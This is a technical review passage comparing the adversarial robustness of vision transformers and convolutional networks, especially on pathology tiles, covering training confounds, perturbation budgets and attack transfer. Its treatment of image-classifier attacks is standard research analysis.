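Most comparisons so far used networks that others had already trained and published. These networks differ in more than their use of attention or convolution. Their developers usually chose different pretraining images, augmentations (ways of distorting the images during training), optimisers and numbers of epochs (passes through the data). The networks also differ in size and sometimes in input resolution.

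Some of these factors can change robustness by themselves. When Shao and colleagues compared two transformers with the same architecture, the one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation was 20 percentage points more accurate under attack. Resolution may also matter. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an attacker's total effect grows with the number of pixel values, and an image 384 pixels wide has almost three times as many as one 224 pixels wide. A difference in robustness between two published networks therefore does not show that attention caused it.

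Let R(a, t) be the robustness of architecture a after training recipe t. Published comparisons usually set a transformer with its own recipe T against a CNN with its own recipe C. The gap between them has two parts:

R(ViT, T) − R(CNN, C) = [R(ViT, T) − R(CNN, T)] + [R(CNN, T) − R(CNN, C)]

The first bracket is the difference between the architectures when both are trained with the transformer's recipe. The second is what the CNN gains by switching to that recipe. Without a value for R(CNN, T), either bracket could account for the whole gap. Measuring R(CNN, T) requires training a CNN with the transformer's recipe.

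### Matching the recipes on photographs

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that Shao and colleagues had compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights with a transformer with about 86 million, and that the networks also differed in training data, schedule and augmentation. Bai, Mei and colleagues instead compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, and the networks reached 76.9% and 76.8% accuracy, respectively.

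Against faint perturbations, the transformer, DeiT-S, was slightly more accurate than the ResNet, with 22.1% against 17.8% under AutoAttack at 0.26 grey levels. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of 27 points rather than 4, but they used a larger, more heavily pretrained transformer and a different set of test images. Even the 4-point gap could come from training, because DeiT-S was trained with a different optimiser and with strong augmentation, which the ResNet did not have.

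Bai and colleagues did match the augmentation for a different attack, the Texture Patch Attack, which covers up to 10% of the image with a few textured pieces. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ordinary ResNet 19.7%. They then trained ResNets with the three kinds of augmentation used for DeiT-S. RandAug applies random distortions, MixUp blends two images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. With all three, the ResNet's accuracy under attack rose to 48.6%. CutMix alone raised it to 49.1%, probably because it trains the network on images with foreign pieces in them.

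The group also tested the networks on images that no attacker had altered: unusually hard photographs (ImageNet-A), photographs with faults such as noise and blur (ImageNet-C), and photographs with their local texture replaced (Stylized-ImageNet). The table splits each gap as in the equation above.

| Test | Whole gap | CNN's gain from the transformer's recipe | Gap under the same recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
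| Texture Patch Attack | 28.0 | 28.9 | −0.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 9.0 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 4.7 | −0.1 | 4.8 |

The figures are percentage points of accuracy, except for ImageNet-C, which uses its own error score. The ResNet in the first row was trained with only the transformer's augmentation, not its optimiser.

Augmentation closed the gap on adversarial texture patches, but the full transformer training recipe closed little of the gap on natural distribution shifts. Distillation did not help the CNN much either. A ResNet distilled from DeiT-S scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A, compared with 12.2% for its teacher, while a DeiT-S distilled from a ResNet scored 10.9%, more than twice its teacher's 4.5%. This is good evidence that architecture matters for some kinds of robustness, though not necessarily for adversarial robustness.

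AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both ordinarily trained networks to zero at a perturbation budget of 4 grey levels, so Bai and colleagues compared them after adversarial training, which adds perturbations to the training images. The table shows how the result depended on the training recipe and on the activation function, the non-linear step that follows a layer's weighted sums.

| Network | Activation | Recipe | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100-step PGD |
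|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | CNN | 66.8% | 32.3% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | CNN | 67.4% | 40.3% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | CNN | 59.9% | 31.9% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | transformer | 66.5% | 40.3% |

ReLU, the usual activation in CNNs, returns max(0, x), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. GELU, the usual activation in transformers, returns x · Φ(x), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and its slope changes smoothly. Adversarial training uses gradients to find perturbations, and the jump in ReLU's slope makes this training less effective. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised the ResNet's accuracy under attack by 8 points, to about the same level as the transformer's. The two models also had nearly equal accuracy under AutoAttack, at 35.51% and 35.50%. Training the transformer with the CNN's recipe lowered its accuracy by 8 points, which left it no better than the ordinary ResNet.

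Bai and colleagues describe the change to GELU as adopting the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of a network's architecture. The rest of the recipe did not help the ResNet here: its adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with strong augmentation. The experiment therefore shows that a network can reach this level of robustness without attention, but not that training explains the difference. The case that matters most for the 2022 pathology study is faint perturbations applied to networks without adversarial training, and the group did not test a ResNet with GELU or with the transformer's augmentation in that case.

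### Newer CNNs and two ideas of fairness

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) describes the reverse experiment, which kept the training fixed and varied the CNN. All the networks were about the size of DeiT-S and used its standard 300-epoch training recipe. ResNets with depth-wise convolutions, which filter each feature map separately, matched DeiT-S on clean images but remained much less robust on altered ones. The paper attributes the transformer's advantage to its architecture. This does not show that attention is responsible, because a transformer also differs from a ResNet in its activation function, normalisation and division of the image into patches.

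ConvNeXt, a family of CNNs from 2022, borrows many of the transformer's design choices and much of its training recipe but has no attention, so comparing it with transformers helps isolate the effect of attention. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared ConvNeXt and BiT with two families of transformer, ViT and Swin. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet, but each kept its own training recipe.

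Pinto and colleagues trained networks on images that paired a handwritten digit with a small photograph, either of which was enough to give the class. For example, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. They then tested the networks with one half replaced at random. Every network still scored at least 95% when the photographs were random, but only 48% to 53%, about the same as guessing, when the digits were random. The transformers, even ViT, whose attention can relate any two parts of the image from the first layer, had relied on the easier half, the digit, just as the CNNs had.

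Pinto and colleagues also measured how much accuracy each network lost when an object appeared against the background of another class. The loss was 7.0 points for the smallest BiT, 4.3 for a Base-size ViT and 3.5 for a Base-size ConvNeXt. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, transformers did both best and worst, with 47.2% for the Large ViT and 27.0% for the Base-size Swin. Overall, they found no clear winner.

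These tests cover natural changes and misleading cues, not adversarial perturbations, so they do not contradict the 2022 pathology results. But they weaken the general inference that transformers did better because of attention. They also suggest that an older CNN is not representative of CNNs in general. BiT, the family that the control in the pathology study came from, did worse than ConvNeXt on backgrounds at every size. Pinto and colleagues speculate that design choices such as GELU and a different normalisation narrow the gap.

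Pinto and colleagues also disagree with Bai and colleagues about what makes a comparison fair. Bai and colleagues made DeiT's recipe more like the ResNet's by cutting its training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its regularisation, but this weakened the transformer. DeiT-S reached 76.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 79.9% when trained for 300 epochs. Pinto and colleagues let each network keep the recipe that suits it, because practitioners want to know which model works best. Their approach is better for choosing a model, though matched recipes are better for finding out why models differ. The 2022 pathology study drew both kinds of conclusion from one comparison.

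### What the pathology study held fixed

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used the same kidney-cancer cohorts, tile preparation, attacks and attack budgets for the ResNet-50, BiT and the transformer. The ResNet and the transformer were also about equally accurate before the attacks. The differences in robustness therefore cannot come from one network having easier slides or a weaker attack setting.

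But each network started from published weights, and the three differed in size, pretraining data and pretraining method. The standard ResNet also uses ReLU activations, while the standard transformer uses GELU. Training all three on the same kidney tiles afterwards does not remove these differences, because the networks start from different features.

The BiT control shows only that a larger CNN with more pretraining is not necessarily as robust as the transformer. Ruling out pretraining entirely as an explanation requires assuming that extra data would affect transformers and CNNs alike, and the study included no transformer with less pretraining to test this.

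Benz and colleagues' experiments on photographs suggest that the assumption is wrong. The next table gives their PGD results at 0.3 grey levels, excluding the images that each network misclassified before the attack. This exclusion assumes that those images stayed misclassified under attack.

| Network | Extra pretraining | Share of correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, Large | yes | 55% |
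| ViT, Large | no | 71% |
| ViT, Base | yes | 60% |
| ViT, Base | no | 63% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | no | 85% |

Extra pretraining was associated with more robustness in the transformers, especially the Large one, and with slightly less in the ResNet. If the same holds for tissue images, BiT's poor result is little evidence of how much pretraining helped the pathology transformer. Still, the weakest transformer in the table did better than the best ResNet. Benz and colleagues warn that with publicly available models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors".

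The tumour-detection study by Deininger and colleagues did not involve attacks, but it shows how easily such factors enter work on pathology. They first trained their small transformer with Adam, the optimiser they used for the ResNet-18, but it classified tiles less well than the ResNet. They then switched the transformer to sharpness-aware minimisation, which was a sensible way to get two equally accurate networks. But if the transformer then withstood attacks better than the ResNet, the optimiser could be the reason.

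Their pretraining on tissue also differed. The transformer learned from 8,747 slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas using the DINO method, and the ResNet learned from a different collection using the BYOL method. With the pretrained weights frozen, the transformer's features worked better on four of five tasks. Deininger and colleagues attributed this mainly to the greater variety of tissue in the transformer's training data.

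### How much transformers differ from one another

If the transformer architecture itself made networks robust, transformers should resist the same attack about equally well. Marza and colleagues in effect tested this by including adversarial attacks in their THUNDER benchmark. They froze the weights of 23 foundation models and trained a linear classifier on each model's features for each of 12 tile-classification datasets. They then attacked each model and its classifier together with five-step PGD on up to 10,000 test tiles per dataset. They measured the drop in F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a class's cases that the classifier finds with the share of its findings that are right.

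| ε | Smallest drop in F1 | Largest drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 4.0 (Virchow2) | 25.6 (CLIP-L/14) |
| 0.0015 | 33.6 (Virchow2) | 75.3 (CONCH 1.5) |
| 0.035 | 65.6 (CLIP-B/32) | 81.1 (H-optimus-1) |

The first two budgets have the same numerical values as the weakest and strongest PGD attacks in the 2022 study, but they may not represent the same change to the image. For pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the three budgets correspond to 0.06, 0.38 and 8.9 grey levels. But Marza and colleagues apply ε to a "normalized image". If normalizing included dividing the colour values by their standard deviation, as is common, the real changes were roughly a quarter as large, and models that use different constants for this step faced slightly different attacks.

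The middle budget separates the models best, because nearly all failed at the largest one. Models with low initial scores also had less room to drop. CLIP-B/32, a general-purpose model trained on photographs and captions, had the smallest drop at the largest budget but also the lowest balanced accuracy on clean tiles. At the middle budget, Virchow2's F1 fell from about 83 to about 49, and CONCH 1.5's fell from about 81 to about 6. The average drop was 42 points for the 11 vision-only pathology models and 59 points for the six trained on both images and text.

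All 23 models are transformers, so their common architecture cannot explain why some lost twice as much as others. The variation remains even among models of the same size and patch width. The next table groups the models this way and gives their drops at the middle budget.

| Design | Drop in F1 at ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Phikon 34.4, ImageNet ViT 46.8, CONCH 55.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | UNI 42.8, ImageNet ViT 44.0, KEEP 44.7, Phikon-v2 45.6, CONCH 1.5 75.3 |
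| ViT-L/14 | Hibou-L 40.0, DINOv2-L 64.5, CLIP-L 67.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | Virchow2 33.6, UNI2-h 34.3, Virchow 41.1 |
| ViT-G/14 | Midnight 36.4, H-optimus-0 44.2, H-optimus-1 58.0 |

Comparing Hibou-L with DINOv2-L is especially useful because they share a design and a self-supervised training method, DINOv2. Hibou-L was trained on tissue images and DINOv2-L on ordinary images, and Hibou-L lost 24.5 points less. But more tissue data does not always help. The three models in the last row also share a design and a training method. Midnight, trained on about 12,000 slides, was the most robust of the three, and H-optimus-1, trained on a million, was the least.

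Input resolution may partly explain CONCH 1.5's poor result. The model has as many weights as UNI, but Marza and colleagues needed 3.6 times as long to compute its features for the same datasets. They attribute some of the differences in running time to how each model transforms its input images. A larger input would explain the extra time, and it would also give an attacker more pixel values to change. If input size did affect the result, some of the variation among the ViT-L/16 models comes from neither architecture nor training in the usual sense.

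These results don't show that CNNs are as robust as transformers. The benchmark software accepts CNNs, but the published comparison tested only transformers, and all 23 could in principle be more robust than any CNN. The spread among them does show that a transformer architecture doesn't guarantee robustness. A model that loses 75 points of F1 to an invisible perturbation is useless under attack, even if a CNN would do worse.

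### Whether the cause matters to a buyer

Those who favour transformers can accept most of this and still defend their recommendation. A hospital chooses among models that are already trained, so if the transformers on offer are regularly more robust, it should take one even if nobody knows why. Pinto and colleagues reason similarly when they compare each network at its best, since a practitioner will choose the best model that fits the available computing power.

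The reply is right about what a buyer needs, but it depends on a consistent gap between transformers and CNNs, and the 2022 study compared only one transformer with two CNNs. The THUNDER results make it doubtful that architecture family predicts robustness well enough to guide a purchase. Virchow2 and CONCH 1.5 are both transformers, so the advice to use a transformer doesn't help a buyer choose between them. A buyer would learn far more by attacking the candidate models, which took Marza and colleagues about seven hours per model on a single graphics processor for all 12 datasets.

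The cause also matters after the purchase. H-optimus-1 has the same design and training method as H-optimus-0 and scores slightly higher on clean tiles, but it loses 58 points at the middle budget, compared with 44 for H-optimus-0. A buyer who relied on the architecture would not expect robustness to change if a supplier replaced the older model with the newer one. For a developer who already has a working CNN, the choice between retraining and replacing it depends on the cause. If augmentation or the activation function accounts for most of the gap, changing those may be much cheaper than moving to a new architecture and validating the product again.

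### An experiment that would separate the causes

To settle the question for pathology, a group would have to train the networks itself and vary one factor at a time. It could compare four networks of similar size: a ResNet with ReLU, the same ResNet with GELU, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. All four would train on the same tiles at the same resolution. They could also use the same self-supervised method, because DINO also works for CNNs, as Deininger and colleagues note. The group would train each network with the CNN's recipe and with the transformer's, using both a small and a large set of slides for each recipe. With five random seeds for each combination, this comes to 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 80 training runs, which is feasible for networks as small as those of Deininger and colleagues.

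The attacks should include AutoAttack, run at several perturbation budgets and on slides from another hospital. If training explains the gap, a ResNet trained with the transformer's recipe will be about as robust as the transformer. If attention is the cause, the transformer will be more robust than the ConvNeXt under both recipes. A large difference between the two ResNets would suggest that the activation function is responsible.

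The effects of architecture and training may also not be fully separable. When Bai and colleagues trained both kinds of model adversarially, the transformer did badly with the CNN's recipe, and the ResNet's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser. If the same holds for tissue images, robustness depends on how well architecture and training fit together, and neither accounts for a fixed share of the gap.

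## How the result depends on perturbation size and attack strength

For every tile and network there is some smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. If r is its size, an ideal attack with budget ε succeeds on exactly those tiles where r is no larger than ε:

S(ε) = share of tiles with r ≤ ε

The success rate S can therefore only rise as the budget grows. A comparison of two networks at one budget may not hold at another, since networks that differ widely at a small budget may both fail completely at a larger one.

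### The budgets used in pathology

Perturbation budgets in pathology studies differ by a factor of several hundred. The three main attack strengths in the 2022 kidney and stomach study are at the small end. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, the journal version of their 2025 paper) used a budget close to the largest, adding a fixed noise pattern to every tile. *Combating Extreme Adversarial Vulnerabilities in WSI Classification* (Yao, 2022) falls in between. It altered only a few tiles per slide, chosen partly using the classifier's attention scores.

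| Study | Part of the image changed | Largest change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Foote and colleagues | whole tile | 0.5 at the lowest setting |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | whole tile | 0.06, 0.19, 0.38 and 25.5 |
| Yao | at most 0.2% of the slide's pixels | 3 |
| Marza and colleagues | whole tile | 0.06, 0.38 and 8.9, or about a quarter of these |
| Wang and colleagues | whole tile, same pattern each time | 20 |

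An attacker who targets a slide chooses how many tiles to alter, so the perturbation budget includes that number as well as the limit per pixel. *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of tiles and the attack method mattered more than the size of the perturbation.

The figures for the 2022 study assume that pixel values ran from 0 to 1, which the article does not state. Its visibility test, described below, rules out strengths measured in grey levels, because a doctor saw the strongest noise, at 0.5, and nobody could see a change of half a grey level. A range of 0 to 1 is also the usual convention, and the Square Attack in torchattacks, a software library of adversarial attacks, requires it. The group may instead have applied ε to normalised images, as Marza and colleagues did. With the usual ImageNet constants, the three small strengths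 would then be about 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 grey levels. Either way, all three are below half a grey level.

### How much more change the transformer needs

The success rates at these small strengths show how far apart the two curves are. At the weakest setting, PGD changed the ResNet's prediction on 65 of 450 kidney tiles. To change the transformer's prediction on 65 tiles, it needed the strongest of the three settings, which is six times as large. Three other attacks agree closely:

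| Attack | ResNet, ε = 0.00025 | ViT, ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 60 tiles | 58 tiles |
| PGD | 65 tiles | 65 tiles |
| FAB | 57 tiles | 54 tiles |
| AutoAttack | 61 tiles | 60 tiles |

The transformer's advantage is better described as a factor of six in perturbation size than as a ratio of success rates, which fell from 6.5 to 3.5 under PGD as the budget grew. An attacker can offset this advantage with little extra change, increasing the perturbation from 0.06 to 0.38 grey levels. PGD changed half of the ResNet's predictions at 0.38 grey levels, so if the factor stayed at six for larger budgets, it would change half of the transformer's at about 2.3. This is an extrapolation, but it is consistent with Shao and colleagues' attacks on photographs, where the transformer's lead was 21 percentage points at 0.26 grey levels and had almost vanished at 2.6.

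### Changes too small to save

Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attack adds 0.38 to a pixel value of 120, the software rounds the result, 120.38, back to 120 when it saves the file. If the attack subtracts 0.38, the result is 119.62, which also rounds to 120. An attack that changes every value by less than half a grey level therefore produces a saved file identical to the original, and the network gives the same output.

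This is a derivation, not an experimental result, and it depends on three conditions.

- The software must round to the nearest whole number. Some programs simply drop the fraction, which turns 119.62 into 119. The attack's reductions then survive, enlarged to a full level, while its increases vanish.
- The values must be whole numbers before the attack. Colour normalisation produces fractions, and a value of 120.3 plus 0.38 is 120.68, which becomes 121. If the fractions are evenly spread, a change of 0.38 moves about 38% of the values by a full level. The average change is still 0.38, so much of the attack may survive.
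- The attacker must make the change at the resolution of the saved file. If the software shrinks a 512-pixel tile to 224 pixels by averaging, each new pixel combines about five old ones. Raising one of those five by a full level raises the average by about 0.2, so an edited file can deliver a change of less than half a level to the network.

An attacker can apply the exact 2022 perturbations only after the software has decoded the image, for example by tampering with the preprocessing code or by sending decimal values to a service that accepts them. Someone with that much access to a hospital's system could often overwrite the diagnosis directly. Replacing files in the image archive would not reproduce the exact perturbations unless the files store more than 8 bits per colour.

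Rounding does not make a network safe from attackers who can edit the image file, because they can change pixel values by one full grey level and choose the values where the loss is most sensitive. The 2022 study's perturbation budgets jump from 0.38 grey levels to 25.5, so it does not show how the two networks compare under such an attack.

### The largest budget and what a doctor could see

At ε = 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels, the transformer's advantage almost disappears. The table gives the share of the 450 tiles whose predicted class changed.

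| Attack at ε = 0.1 | ResNet | BiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.2% | 62.0% | 55.1% |
| PGD | 64.0% | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| Square | 54.9% | 58.0% | 55.8% |
| FAB | 52.0% | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| AutoAttack | 54.9% | 58.0% | 55.8% |

Under PGD, the ResNet's rate was only 1.05 times the transformer's. Under Square, FAB and AutoAttack, the transformer did slightly worse than the ResNet. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues consider these results of little practical importance because they judge a perturbation size of 0.1 to be "at the threshold for human perception".

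The threshold was higher in their own measurements. They attacked three kidney tiles with PGD at 50 strengths from 0 to 0.5 and asked one doctor, who did not know the strengths, whether each image contained noise. A logistic regression fitted to the answers gave a threshold of 0.19 for perturbations computed on the ResNet and 0.13 for those computed on the transformer. Such a threshold is normally the strength at which the observer reports noise half the time. If that holds here, the doctor would have missed noise more often than not at 0.1, the budget at which the transformer loses its advantage.

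The thresholds are doubtful because, on a scale of 0 to 1, they correspond to 48 and 33 grey levels, which is a lot of noise to miss. At 20 grey levels, Wang and colleagues describe attacked images in one dataset as "visually almost indistinguishable" from the originals, yet report "clear visual perturbations" in another. If the 2022 budgets applied to normalised images, the thresholds would be roughly 11 and 7 grey levels, which is more plausible. Alternatively, PGD may not have used its whole budget. For example, ten steps of one grey level can move a pixel by at most 10 levels, even if the budget allows 48.

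One observer also cannot show how much doctors differ, and three tiles cover little of the variety in tissue, which matters because noise is easier to notice on a smooth background than among crowded nuclei. These limitations don't affect the claim that the three small strengths are invisible, since even the largest is almost 90 times smaller than the lower threshold.

The doctor noticed the transformer's perturbations at about two thirds of the strength needed to notice the convolutional network's, possibly because the transformer's follow the borders of its patches. Perturbations with the same budget may therefore not be equally visible, and an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may be limited to weaker ones against a transformer. With so few tiles, the difference could also be chance.

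### Irregularities in the attack results

In the kidney study, AutoAttack changed fewer predictions than PGD in nine of twelve comparisons on ordinarily trained networks. The difference was at most seven tiles at the small perturbation budgets, but 23 to 41 tiles at ε = 0.1. This is unexpected because AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built partly from PGD, succeeds if any of its component attacks does, so it should do at least as well as PGD alone.

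It is also strange that 36% of the ResNet's predictions survived PGD at 25.5 grey levels. Foote and colleagues flipped every prediction of a smaller ResNet with a perturbation of half a grey level. On photographs, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Bai and colleagues' ordinary networks to zero at 4 grey levels.

The method of calculating success rates could explain both irregularities. *Less is more*, a study of AutoAttack's components, uses the common definition, in which an adversarial example starts from a correctly classified image. But apart from a few coarsely rounded values, the success rates in the kidney study are all multiples of 1/450, so the group must have divided by all 450 tiles, including any that the network had already misclassified. The torchattacks code for Square Attack leaves misclassified tiles unchanged. With such code, the success rate cannot exceed the network's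 accuracy before the attack.

The results at ε = 0.1 look like such a ceiling. Square and AutoAttack succeeded on the same number of tiles for each network, with 247 for the ResNet, 261 for BiT and 251 for the transformer. If each network had classified that many tiles correctly, both attacks succeeded on every one of them. PGD may have perturbed the misclassified tiles too and moved some from one wrong class to another, which would explain its higher rates. The ResNet's 288 changed predictions would then consist of the 247 correct ones and 41 of the 203 wrong ones. The 36% that "survived" would be tiles that were misclassified before the attack and kept the same wrong label.

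An accuracy of 55% to 58% on single tiles is plausible for three classes with weak labels, because averaging 100 tiles can still give a good result for the patient. If this explanation is right, AutoAttack at ε = 0.0015 flipped 89% of the ResNet's correct predictions and 24% of the transformer's. The transformer's advantage under small perturbations would then be real, and all three networks would have failed completely at 25.5 grey levels. The accuracy on the same 450 tiles without an attack would confirm or refute this explanation.

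Counting does not explain everything, and the attacks may also have been badly tuned. On BiT, single-step FGSM changed slightly more predictions than multi-step PGD at all three small budgets, although extra steps should help. AutoAttack found 48 more vulnerable tiles than PGD at ε = 0.00075 and 51 more at ε = 0.0015, so PGD missed many perturbations that would have fooled BiT. A poor step size could be the cause, because a step much larger than the budget pushes pixel values to the edge of the permitted range at every update and prevents fine adjustments.

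The running times give a rough idea of the number of PGD steps. PGD took 31 times as long as single-step FGSM on the ResNet, 29 times on BiT and 23 times on the transformer. If computing gradients took most of the time, PGD ran for a few dozen steps. That may be enough, but only a test with more steps would show whether it is.

AutoAttack's times are harder to explain. It took 3.56 seconds per image on BiT, less than PGD (3.78), FAB (4.47) or Square (47.72) took alone. AutoAttack can save time by running its later attacks only on images that the earlier ones failed to make the model misclassify. At ε = 0.1, few images would remain for the slow Square Attack, but at the smallest budget most would. The article gives one time per attack without stating the perturbation budget. The group may have timed AutoAttack at ε = 0.1, or used a version with fewer steps or queries.

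Gradient masking can also weaken PGD. The Square Attack results make it an unlikely explanation for the transformer's robustness, but it could have contributed to BiT's results, where the single-step attack was more effective than the multi-step one.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of these networks should report attack success over a range of perturbation sizes, including 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, which an image file can store and a pathologist may well overlook. The full curve would show whether the factor of six persists across sizes and where each network fails. The comparison should measure success the same way for every attack, preferably as the share of initially correctly classified tiles that become misclassified, and should also report the accuracy before the attack.

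Each attack also needs a convergence test to confirm that more steps and new random starting points no longer raise its success rate. At a very large budget, the attack should defeat every undefended network. Its success rate should also not fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. AdvDrop may have failed this last check in the kidney study, where its success rate against the ResNet fell from 68.7% to 55.8% as its setting rose from 20 to 60. If higher settings allow more detail to be removed, the attack did not find the best perturbation at 60.

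Running AutoAttack does not replace these tests. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's untargeted versions of PGD, which accept any wrong class, are fast but less effective, while its targeted versions, which aim for a particular wrong class, are very effective but need a lot of compute. A study should therefore name the version it used. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's own untargeted attack is almost as effective as the targeted one and needs little compute, which would make it easier to test many perturbation budgets.

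Even the full AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers, including vision transformers, with a small convolutional network placed in front. After a short training run, they were highly resistant to gradient attacks, but only because their gradients were masked. Square Attack partly exposed this weakness, but it too failed when the model was chosen at random from several of this kind. On three photograph datasets, these randomized ensembles came close to the best known accuracy under AutoAttack, but their accuracy fell to almost zero under attacks designed for them.

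Tests on a transformer should therefore include an attack that targets attention, such as Patch-Fool, and tests on a CNN should include one that exploits its convolutions just as directly. Tailoring an attack only to the transformer biases the comparison in favour of the CNN. Without tailored attacks for either network, the comparison may favour the transformer, since most standard attacks were developed before transformers.

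Finally, the group should save each attacked tile as an 8-bit image, reload it and run it through the full pipeline, including colour normalisation and resizing. For attacks on a slide file, the group should also apply the scanner's usual compression, because JPEG discards fine detail and can change pixel values more than rounding does. The success rate after reloading is the relevant one for an attacker who can only replace files.

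## Whether attacks transfer between convolutional networks and transformers

An attacker who can replace files in a hospital's image archive may not have access to the weights or outputs of the network that analyzes them, and would then be limited to transfer attacks. If perturbations rarely transferred between CNNs and transformers, the choice of architecture would offer some protection against such an attacker, even if both kinds of network fail under white-box attacks.

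### Why a perturbation made on one network can fool another

Two networks trained for the same task are likely to rely on the same evidence. For example, if crowded, dark nuclei indicate a tumour, both networks will probably respond to them, and a perturbation that imitates such nuclei may mislead both.

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues can be extended to show how little the networks need to have in common. Let sᵢ be the surrogate's gradient for pixel value i, and tᵢ the target's. One FGSM step computed on the surrogate changes the target's loss by approximately

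ΔL ≈ ε · Σᵢ tᵢ · sign(sᵢ)

Suppose that all n of the target's gradients have size m, and that the signs of the two gradients agree for a share q of the pixel values. Each agreement adds εm to the loss and each disagreement subtracts it, so

ΔL ≈ εmn(2q − 1)

At q = 0.5 the contributions cancel and the attack does not transfer. At q = 0.55 it has a tenth of its white-box effect, which on a 224-pixel tile is still about 39 times the typical effect of random noise of the same strength. In this simple model, an attacker can make up for the lost effect by using ten times the perturbation budget. This may be why transfer studies typically allow perturbations of 8 to 20 grey levels, although white-box attacks on tissue tiles can succeed with less than one.

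Attacks probably transfer less well between CNNs and transformers than within either family. CNNs depend more on fine detail than transformers do, and perturbations made on a transformer tend to follow patch borders, which a CNN does not have. These differences do not predict how much transfer remains.

### Transfer in both directions on photographs

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, measured how well attacks transferred between seven ImageNet networks: three transformers, two BiT models and two ordinary ResNets. For each pair, they took 1,000 photographs that both networks classified correctly, attacked one network and counted how many of the perturbed photographs the other misclassified. They used FGSM, PGD and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a multi-step variant of FGSM in which each step keeps part of the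 direction of earlier ones, and reported the result for whichever attack transferred best. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most about 16 grey levels.

The next table groups their 42 results by family. The means are unweighted.

| Surrogate → target | Pairs | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer → transformer | 6 | 28% | 59% | 91% |
| CNN → CNN | 12 | 12% | 38% | 89% |
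| Transformer → CNN | 12 | 23% | 35% | 44% |
| CNN → transformer | 12 | 8% | 17% | 27% |

Mahmood and colleagues concluded that the transfer of attacks between CNNs and transformers is remarkably low. This holds for perturbations made on CNNs and applied to transformers, but it is hard to defend in the other direction, because perturbations made on transformers fooled CNNs almost as often as those made on other CNNs did.

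Architecture family is also a rough guide to which networks share weaknesses. Perturbations from the larger BiT, a CNN, fooled the smaller BiT on 28% of photographs, while those from a Base-size transformer fooled it on 41% and those from a ResNet-50 on 55%. Among the transformers, perturbations from the Base-size model fooled a Large one on 89% of photographs when the Large one took 224-pixel images, but on only 40% when it took 512-pixel images. Pathology models also differ in the tile size they expect, so two transformers can be poor surrogates for each other for reasons unrelated to attention.

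The low transfer rates from CNNs to transformers may occur because CNN perturbations lack whatever transformers respond to, or because transformers are harder to fool with any transferred perturbation. Results from a study designed to improve transfer help distinguish between these explanations.

### What a better attack changes

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, suspected that transformers made poor surrogates because the attacks did not use them well. Adversarial photographs made with MIM on the tiny version of DeiT fooled a Large vision transformer 63.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those made on the Base version, which has about 17 times as many weights. Base, as the better network, should have learned more general features, so the group looked for features that the attack was missing.

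A standard attack increases the loss computed from the class token after the last layer. But every layer of a transformer outputs a class token, and the final classifier can take any of them as input. Naseer and colleagues therefore treated a 12-layer transformer as 12 classifiers and attacked them all at once, a method they call self-ensemble. A perturbation that fools many classifiers is less likely to depend on features specific to one of them.

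The classifiers at the first six layers, however, had close to zero accuracy, because training had fitted the final classifier only to the class token from the last layer. The group therefore added a small module after each layer, a step they call token refinement. Each module arranges the 196 patch vectors in a 14 by 14 grid, passes them through a convolutional block, averages the result and adds it to a linearly transformed class token. The group kept the transformer's weights fixed and trained the modules for one pass through ImageNet.

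The table gives fooling rates, meaning the share of 5,000 photographs whose predicted class changed under an attack with a budget of 16 grey levels. VGG-19 is an older CNN.

| Surrogate and attack | ResNet-152 | BiT-50 | ViT, Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, MIM | 47.0% | 36.2% | 12.8% |
| DeiT-B, MIM | 44.7% | 37.0% | 57.5% |
| DeiT-B, MIM with self-ensemble | 54.3% | 45.3% | 70.4% |
| DeiT-B, MIM with self-ensemble and refinement | 70.2% | 61.6% | 81.3% |

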